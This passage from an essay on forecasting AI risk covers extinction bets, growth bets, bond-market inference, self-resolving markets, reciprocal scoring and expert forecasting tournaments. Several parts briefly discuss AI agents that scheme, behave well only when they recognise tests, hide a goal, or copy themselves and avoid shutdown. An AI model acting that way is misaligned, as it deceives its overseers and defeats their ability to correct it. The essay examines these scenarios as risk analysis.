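$$\frac{0.101}{1+0.101}\approx 9.2\%$$

More papers with the same assumption could never bring it below 9%. Each paper may be correct about its own experiment, and the error comes only from treating the papers as independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be common, because the agents share weights and training data and the human reviewers share biases.

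Debate would not obviously solve this. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing protocols mostly recombine the parts of a claim by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection, since the estimator assigns probabilities to the parts jointly and can represent ten papers that are either all right or all wrong. But it still ultimately depends on reliable human judgements, including on questions such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Experts disagree about such questions, and people's judgements may be biased in one direction.

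In most fields, forecasters discover that they are overconfident when events turn out differently from their forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely check these assessments that way, because a company that was too optimistic might deploy a scheming agent before discovering the mistake. There would also be few cases to check. Suppose a company assessed 20 generations of agents and gave each a 1% chance of scheming. If the true chance were 5%, the company would still have a 36% chance of seeing no schemers, even if it could notice every one.

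Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions with known answers. Researchers could ask agents to forecast sets of related events, to test whether they combine correlated evidence properly. They could also give agents the records of completed research projects whose results the agents had not seen in training, or have non-experts judge work that experts can check. A Sceptic could bet on all of these and collect any winnings. But Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to concentrate an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to find them. Practice questions may miss those mistakes, because people must be able to check the answers.

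## Bets on extinction and on an economy transformed by AI

A bet on human extinction has a clear enough outcome, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if it happens. Money can also lose its value without extinction. After a collapse there may be little to buy, and in an economy that AI has made enormously rich, another thousand dollars may hardly matter to anyone. The price of a ticket on such an event therefore depends on both how likely the event is and what money would be worth if it happened.

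### Tickets that pay in devalued money

Suppose a bettor gives an event probability *p* and thinks that a dollar would then be worth a fraction *m* of its usual value. A ticket pays 1 dollar if the event occurs, and the two sides settle up only once they know the outcome. At a price of *q*, the bettor either gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *m*, or loses *q* dollars at full value. The bettor breaks even when

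$$pm(1-q)=(1-p)\,q\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{pm}{pm+1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, this gives 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, so someone who thinks the event is as likely as not would pay only about 9 cents for the ticket. If the bettor had to pay in advance, while money still had its full value, the price would fall to *pm*, or 5 cents. With *m* = 0, the price is zero for every probability below 1.

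The same formula run backwards gives the probability that could lie behind a market price of 1 cent:

| Value of a dollar if the event occurs | Probability behind a price of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

A market price near zero therefore provides no information about the probability of extinction. People who expect extinction have no reason to buy the ticket, and anyone can sell it without risk, as did whoever accepted the bet that the world would end in the 1999 eclipse. A price of 3 cents would be no more informative. To sell at that price, a trader might have to lock up 97 cents for four years to earn 3, which is less than government bonds pay, so even traders who were certain of survival would have little reason to push the price lower.

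### Paying the believer first

The usual solution is for the person who doubts that the world will end to pay upfront, and for the believer to repay the money with a premium if the world survives. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes paying 100 dollars in 2017 to Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who fears that advanced AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", which avoids most arguments over what counts as doom.

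Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a larger bet in 2024. Grilo transferred 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe 20,000 euros, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Because the terms include heirs, the debt would still be owed if Colbourn died of an unrelated cause. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was about 1 in 10 million a year. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

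To find the break-even probability, let the believer receive 1 dollar now and owe *R* dollars at the deadline if the world survives. Let *v* be the number of dollars at the deadline that the believer would value as much as 1 dollar today, assuming survival. The believer gains on average if *v* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means that

$$p>1-\frac{v}{R}$$

Both bets have *R* = 2. If *v* is 1, the believer needs to think that doom is more likely than not. But most people prefer to have money early, and a small yearly preference adds up over a long bet:

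| Yearly preference for early money | Break-even, 2017 bet | Break-even, 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | none needed | 29% |

Yudkowsky could have accepted the bet without thinking the world had an even chance of ending by 2030. If he discounted future money by 5% a year, a 6% chance would have been enough. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate his $100 would have doubled by 2030 without the bet.

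Shorter deadlines make the test more demanding. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he has since paid Colbourn 250 dollars. If the world survives, Colbourn will owe him 500 dollars plus inflation on 1 January 2030. That would double Caplan's money after inflation in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year.

### An expensive loan

A bank loan has the same structure as a pay-first bet because the borrower gets money now and repays it only if the world still exists. A believer in doom who can borrow more cheaply from a bank than through the bet should do so, however likely doom is, because its probability affects both debts equally.

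In the 2024 bet, Colbourn in effect borrows at about 21% a year on top of inflation. He said he could get loans secured on cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate, a loan of 10,000 euros would have grown to about 14,200 by the deadline, far less than he owes Grilo. He had reasons to prefer the bet, since banks had refused him a mortgage for lack of a stable income, and a crypto lender can seize the collateral if its price falls. But he also said a major motive was to show publicly how serious he was, so part of the 21% pays for publicity and the odds reflect both that motive and his belief.

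The believer also has to use the money before the deadline. Someone who puts it in a savings account gets nothing from it if the world ends, and has to pay back more than the account has earned if the world survives. Colbourn met this condition because the money went straight to PauseAI. He thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. On that view *v* is above 1.9, and the bet makes sense for anyone who gives extinction a probability above 5%. The objection therefore means that Colbourn's acceptance is very weak evidence of the probability he gave extinction, but it does not show that he was irrational.

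Grilo's side of the bet doesn't reveal his probability of extinction either. His calculation didn't include one, because his investments would also be worthless if the world ended. He expected a 5% real return on those investments, which would have turned 1 euro into 1.20 by the deadline. Since the bet would return 2 euros for each one he paid, he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment to match that return, and he put the chance at about 90%.

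Caplan thinks that people who took their pessimism seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be. But a believer who gives doom a 30% chance would still owe the money in the other 70% of cases, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about spending more. Such a person would normally stop saving before starting to borrow, but low savings are hard to interpret. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, points out that not saving makes sense if either extinction or a utopia in which savings don't matter is coming, while most people who don't save are "simply being improvident".

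### Default and collateral

A doubter who pays first has to trust the believer for years. If the believer will repay with probability *d* when the world survives, the expected repayment falls and so does the break-even probability:

$$p>1-\frac{v}{dR}$$

With *v* = 1, *R* = 2 and *d* = 0.6, the believer gains at any probability of doom above 17%, instead of 50%. The most sincere believers may also be the least likely to repay, since someone who is sure that the world will end has no reason to save money to repay the bet.

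Collateral protects the doubter but usually eliminates the believer's gain, which is extra money to spend before the deadline. If Colbourn had received 10,000 euros and locked up 20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would have had 10,000 less to spend. Using an asset that he couldn't easily spend anyway, such as a house, would avoid this. Colbourn was willing to bet up to 250,000 dollars and owned a rental property, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract if the property secured it. Holding the money with a third party would have required both sides to trust that party, and automated contracts that hold cryptocurrency require collateral worth far more than the debt, in case the cryptocurrency's price falls.

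In practice, both bettors rely on reputation. Relying on reputation works for public figures and modest sums, but it rules out an open market where strangers could push the odds towards the best-informed view.

### Betting on growth instead

Bettors could instead choose an event that leaves them alive and able to pay. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of one such bet, made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who take rapid AI-driven growth seriously, bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who doubt it. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Otherwise, Moll and Ho win.

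The bet's terms close several loopholes. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't win the bet. GDP per person counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. If a published growth figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. All sums rise with consumer prices. The parties hold no money in escrow and rely on honour, as Grilo and Colbourn do.

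The stakes imply a probability of 60/300, or 20%. If money keeps its value, the fast-growth side should think the event at least that likely and the other side at most that likely. But people in an economy that has just grown by 15% may value an extra dollar less. If they value it half as much, the earlier formula turns a price of 0.20 into a probability of

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5\times 0.8}\approx 33\%$$

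The fast-growth side should then accept the bet only if it thinks the probability is above 33%, while Moll and Ho could accept even if they thought it was 30%. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 will go to a charity he chooses that works on AI safety or similar risks. He therefore has to consider what such a charity could still achieve after explosive growth has begun, when people may already have made the most important decisions about AI.

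Fox describes one way to deal with this. He and the economist Robin Hanson bet on whether the first dominant artificial general intelligence will be based on copies of human brains. The stake is whatever 3,000 dollars invested in a broad US stock fund at the time of the bet is worth when the bet settles. Bettors whose wealth has grown at the same rate as the fund then risk the same share of their wealth in every outcome, which largely removes the distortion from *m*.

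Growth bets still reveal little about the risk of extinction. If everyone died in 2030 without a year of 15% growth, the doubters would technically win but could not collect. In another bet, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, will win $5,000 if world output by the end of 2044 has at any point been at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he owes $1,000, so the implied probability is 1 in 6. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year. Caplan, who took the other side and will judge the result, writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wanted to cover "lots of possibilities", from a catastrophe to a productivity explosion. But money would probably be worth more than usual after output had halved and less after it had quadrupled, so no single value of *m* fits the bet. The stakes are also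 void if either man dies before the bet is settled, so it doesn't cover extinction either.

### Bets on policy and on survivable disasters

A believer could also bet on the adoption of a policy that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on large data centres or an agreement between the United States and China to restrain AI. If the policy is adopted, the believer wins the bet and is more likely to be alive to spend the winnings.

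Suppose a believer gives the policy a probability *s*, and expects the world to survive with probability *a* if it passes and *b* if it does not. If money is worthless after extinction and keeps its value otherwise, the believer's break-even price is

$$q=\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)\,b}$$

For *s* = 0.2, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, this gives 0.31. The believer should pay up to 31 cents for a ticket that people who see no link between the policy and survival would value at 20 cents. Comparing the two prices reveals only the ratio of the believer's survival probabilities with and without the policy. Someone who expected survival with probability 0.09 if the policy passed and 0.05 if it did not would also pay 31 cents, so we can't tell from the price whether the buyer is mildly pessimistic or almost certain of doom.

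Such bets would also make the market a worse guide to whether the policy will pass, since believers would pay prices above its probability of passing. Money might even be less useful after an excellent policy passes, because a donor who wants to reduce the risk would have less to do. Opponents can also win the money staked on the policy by blocking it, and believers can't spend that money on campaigning for the policy in the meantime.

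Catastrophe bonds deal better with the problem of trust. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. An investor puts money into a trust, which holds it in safe assets. If a specified disaster occurs, the trust pays the money to the insurer. Otherwise the investor gets it back with interest. An AI version could use a survivable trigger, for example insured losses above 10 billion dollars from cyberattacks carried out by AI agents. If the trigger has probability π in a year and the safe interest rate is *i*, an investor who would lose everything breaks even with extra interest of

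$$c=\frac{\pi(1+i)}{1-\pi}$$

With a 2% risk and a safe rate of 4%, that is 2.1 percentage points. The money is in the trust from the first day, so nobody has to rely on the investor to pay.

For these bonds, *m* may well be above 1, because a disaster that also damaged the investor's other holdings would make each lost dollar matter more. If a dollar is worth twice as much after such a disaster, a 2% risk is priced like a 4% risk. The bonds would still be a useful source of probabilities for serious but survivable harm. But the probability of extinction can't be derived from the probability of a 10-billion-dollar loss alone, and a system that took control suddenly might never set off the trigger.

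### Interest rates as a bet on the future

A loan is a pay-first bet, because the lender gives up money now for money later. In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish introduced the idea of using long-term interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or dead, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders.

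Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

$$r=\rho+\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction, while σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.2 to 2. Even at σ = 2, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 16%.

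Extinction has a smaller effect than one might expect. If a bond is worthless after extinction, a probability *p* of extinction within *T* years raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. In percentage points:

| Probability of extinction | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

If investors agreed with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, the ten-year real interest rate would be at least about one percentage point above its baseline. An economist who didn't know that baseline could easily miss the increase.

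Bond prices can reflect the probability that money will become worthless, but the prices of extinction tickets can't. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if two assets pay out on the same future date, the ratio of their prices doesn't depend on this probability, because it reduces both prices by the same proportion. A ticket settled entirely in future dollars has the same defect. A bond's buyer pays today, while money still has value, for dollars received later, so the probability affects the bond's price.

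Chow and colleagues list several exceptions to the rule. Uncertainty about growth can lower interest rates, because people save more when they fear ending up among the losers. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become. And if people care only about their position relative to others, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The last two weaken the link between rates and growth, but not the link between rates and extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

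### What bond markets have shown

In early 2023, long-term real rates were low, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. By mid-October, 30-year US government bonds yielded 5.43% before subtracting inflation, according to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026).

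If the theory is right, these figures rule out a market that confidently expects 30% growth within the next few years. Weaker expectations are harder to rule out. Halperin said it would be hard to infer even 5% growth from interest rates, and the 20% chance in the August growth bet would be harder still to detect. Under the Ramsey assumptions with σ = 1, a one-in-five chance of a single year of 15% growth instead of 2% adds only about 0.3 percentage points to a seven-year rate. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would add 2.3 points, which could fit within the 2.75% that Halperin quoted if the rate would otherwise have been about 0.5%.

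The rise in bond yields also has several competing explanations. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting a productivity boom from AI. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, likewise reports that, by one measure, expectations of stronger growth were the main cause. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real yields in more than a decade to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth or extinction.

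Economists try to separate these causes by looking at how rates move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result is statistically significant over windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but over windows of 30 it is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

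Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that yearly probability would have fallen by a total of 2.9 points, so it would have had to start at least that high. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. AI might enrich investors who save much of their gains, which would raise demand for safe bonds. It might also shift income away from the people who buy government bonds, who would then save more because they expected to be poorer.

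Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which is that good news about AI raises expected tax revenue and makes government debt safer, so yields fall even though investors expect more growth. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases. The results also depend on which releases are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of models with private weights and rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

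Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had passed. They ask whether fiscal, AI, or monetary news could explain all of its rise of about one percentage point since 2020. The changes in the rate over three-day windows around AI releases add up to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

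Yardeni reports that on 15 October 2026 a scare about AI raised fears for growth, and the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two reports of higher inflation than expected. In early November, however, AI shares fell sharply and long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that government deficits, not AI, had been pushing yields up. We can learn little about the risk of extinction from either episode, because lower expected growth should reduce interest rates while a higher expected risk of death should raise them, and the bond market shows only the net change.

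## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Someone who wants a probability of extinction today can't wait to see whether it happens, and bond prices reflect investors' other worries as well as that probability. A sponsor can instead score forecasters against something that will be known sooner. Researchers have tried using a later forecast in the same market, the forecasts of a separate group, events due within a few years, and the forecaster's own answers to related questions. These are all easy to score, but it is much harder to show that a forecaster who does well on them is also right about extinction or about whether an AI has a hidden goal.

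### A market that its last forecaster settles

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions whose answers may never come to light. Take the question of whether a particular AI model has a hidden goal. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and replace the market's current probability with their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability α. The last person to arrive becomes the reference forecaster, whose forecast *r* stands in for the outcome. Someone who moved the market from *p* to *q* receives

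$$r\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A forecaster's score is the logarithmic score of their forecast minus that of the previous forecast, with the last forecast, *r*, replacing the outcome in both. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 20%. The forecaster earns 0.21 if the last forecast is 40%, and loses 0.04 if it is back at 10%. Forecasters could also trade tickets in the same market, and a ticket on the hidden goal would pay 40 cents if the last forecast was 40%.

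The rule rewards a good guess at *r*, which may not be a good guess at the truth. But if you report honestly and everyone after you believes your forecast and adds what they know, you can't predict which way they will move the price, so your own probability is also your best guess at *r*.

But people who believe an honest forecast will also believe a false one. Srinivasan and colleagues imagine a market at 50% and a forecaster whose evidence will support either 99% or 49%. It turns out to support 49%, and reporting that earns almost nothing because it barely moves the price. If the forecaster reports 99% instead, and the market ends with the next person, who knows hardly anything, that person will believe the report. Then *r* will be about 99%, and the forecaster will earn 0.64 by lying.

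Later evidence makes the lie unprofitable. Suppose the people who come afterwards each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time:

| Independent signals after the lie | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.16 |

The market therefore pays the last *k* forecasters a flat fee and scores only those who came before them. Because it ends at random, nobody knows while forecasting whether they will get the fee or a score. With α at 2% and *k* at 20, the market has 50 forecasters on average, and each forecaster has a 67% chance of being scored.

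Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest and trusts the earlier forecasts. The proof needs a large enough *k* and five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and care only about their average payment, and they all know this about one another.
- They all start from the same probabilities.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later forecasters can work out the evidence from the number.
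- Given the truth, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and there is a limit to how strong it can be.

Ordinary prediction markets rely on mostly the same assumptions, except the last. The required *k* depends mostly on how informative the evidence is. If every signal is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that 21 later signals bring the expected value of *r* within one percentage point of a forecaster's real probability, whatever that forecaster reports. If signals are right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee takes about 460 signals.

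Other equilibria exist. If everyone expects everyone else to repeat 10%, each forecaster does best by repeating it, although this earns nothing. In a variant that compares each forecast with one a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited sums. Using a single final reference forecaster limits the sponsor's loss. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments with real forecasters the most important next step.

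Paying forecasters for agreement can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose they all study the same test transcripts, in which the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Everyone, including the last forecaster, puts the probability that the model has a hidden goal at 1%, and the market closes normally. An insider who knew about the goal and moved the price to 99% would lose 4.5 if the last forecaster moved it back to 1%. The same forecast would earn 4.6 in a market that eventually paid out on whether the model had the goal.

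According to the theory, later forecasters would believe the insider, and enough independent evidence would bring *r* close to the truth. But fifty people who have read the same transcripts have only one piece of evidence between them, so the independence assumption fails in the case that matters. A sponsor could address this by recruiting people with different evidence, such as researchers who examine the model's weights and engineers who watch it at work, but the payments would not show whether this had succeeded.

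### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method, which divides forecasters into two groups that can't see each other's answers. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. According to the blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the hope is that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, they will converge on the most accurate answer.

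Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another can produce more than one equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their numbers match. They could all write 0, all write the 100 million that a quick search turns up, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Each outcome is an equilibrium because no one gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and that hard work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only equilibrium.

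Private information creates another problem, because forecasters score better by ignoring anything the other group is unlikely to know. Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering some fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a fact in an untranslated article, but outsiders have almost no chance of finding an AI company's unpublished test results, so an employee who has seen them would still score better by ignoring them.

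Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on recommendations that, according to the paper, look sound in hindsight.

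The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people put in effort and report sensibly, but it couldn't show what happens when a whole field is mistaken. Karger and colleagues respond to worries about shared bias by recruiting only people with strong track records. Their example is superforecasters, the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, who were well calibrated on subjects from elections to pandemics. How far to trust an extinction forecast then depends on how well the same people did on other questions.

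### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial of reciprocal scoring on questions about extinction took place in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For distant questions, participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say.

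The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

*The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would agree on good predictions. After months of discussion, and with prize money on offer, the AI experts' extinction estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

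This disagreement is a problem for reciprocal scoring. An AI expert who believes the probability is 3%, but has to predict the superforecasters' median, should answer 0.38%. A superforecaster predicting the experts' median should answer 3%. Both could score perfectly without changing their minds, so the scores would measure how well each side predicts the other's view, not which side is right. A sponsor who wanted a single official number would get the median of whichever group was chosen as the reference.

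The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* calls the two sides "concerned" and "skeptic". After eight weeks, the concerned side's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't changed their minds. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The median skeptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

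The two sides were much closer on a longer and broader question. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned side 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. A large part of their disagreement is therefore about timing. The concerned side's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

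Reciprocal scoring might still be worthwhile for shorter-term questions. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in one-to-five-year forecasts could save a great many lives in expectation.

### Precursors and conditional trees

The two sides could also bet on something due by 2030. A precursor, or "crux", is an earlier event that would change people's probability of doom. If *A* is the precursor, a coherent forecaster's numbers satisfy

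$$P(\text{doom})=P(A)\,P(\text{doom}\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(\text{doom}\mid\text{not }A)$$

Splitting *A* into further steps gives a conditional tree. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute uses experts' forecasts to build the most informative tree it can.

This example is invented, but its totals match the two medians from 2023. Let *A* be the event that, by 2030, an independent evaluator finds that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

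| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *A* | 50% | 10% |
| Doom if *A* happens | 30% | 1% |
| Doom if it does not | 10% | 0.02% |
| Doom overall | 20% | 0.12% |

The skeptic and the concerned forecaster start about 20 percentage points apart, and each can sincerely expect the other to come round in 2030. If *A* happens, the gap grows to 29 points, even though both have become more worried. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 10. The skeptic thinks the second result is much more likely and expects the gap to shrink by 8 points on average, while the concerned forecaster expects it to stay nearly the same.

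One of the best real precursors in the 2023 project closely resembled *A*. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to one of its top precursors to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. More familiar topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were weak precursors. For both sides, one of the more informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, which again raises the problem of shared error.

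A Sceptic can bet on *A*, and if *A* happens, on the next step in the tree. No bet can test the last step, from the final precursor to extinction. A tree is still useful because its author has to commit to the probabilities in advance. The skeptic in the example has committed to raising P(doom) from 0.12% to 1% if *A* happens. Without that commitment, someone who had lost every bet on the precursors could keep the same P(doom) by lowering the last probability.

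### How the tournament's forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's nearer questions have now come due. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve look like this:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
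| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI. A Sceptic who took the experts' probabilities and bet against the superforecasters' prices, using Kelly's stakes, would have multiplied their money by about 65 on these four questions. This isn't strong evidence, because the questions were picked after the fact as the most surprising ones, and their outcomes aren't independent, since all four depend on the general speed of AI progress.

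Across all 38 questions that had resolved, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology. Individuals in both groups easily beat the public but didn't beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. Applied to extinction, that algorithm would predict survival every year and would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

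An accurate forecaster on near questions might still be wrong about extinction, and the tournament tested this directly. If skill on near questions carried over to extinction, and one side was right about extinction, the most accurate forecasters should have leaned towards that side. The Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, separate good forecasters from bad ones rather poorly, so skill may still carry over. But nobody can currently settle the argument by pointing to one side's better forecasting record. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

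Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasting skill doesn't carry over even between different questions about AI. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired set of predictions from 2021, did well on technology and mostly badly on politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo thinks politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Whether AI causes extinction depends on both as well as technology, so a record of forecasting benchmark scores would cover only part of the question.

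### What the expert panel shows

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a more regular source of near-term forecasts, a monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its members have also mostly been slow to anticipate AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls joining the panel in August 2025 and predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, while most of the panel expected a lower score. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

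Even short-range forecasts went out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Although the panel has been wrong about AI's capabilities, its forecasts of their effects have so far been right. Extinction would be an effect, so the errors about capabilities don't directly imply that the extinction forecasts are wrong.

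The panel's own conditional forecasts provide a way to translate them. In May and June 2026, it estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
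| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

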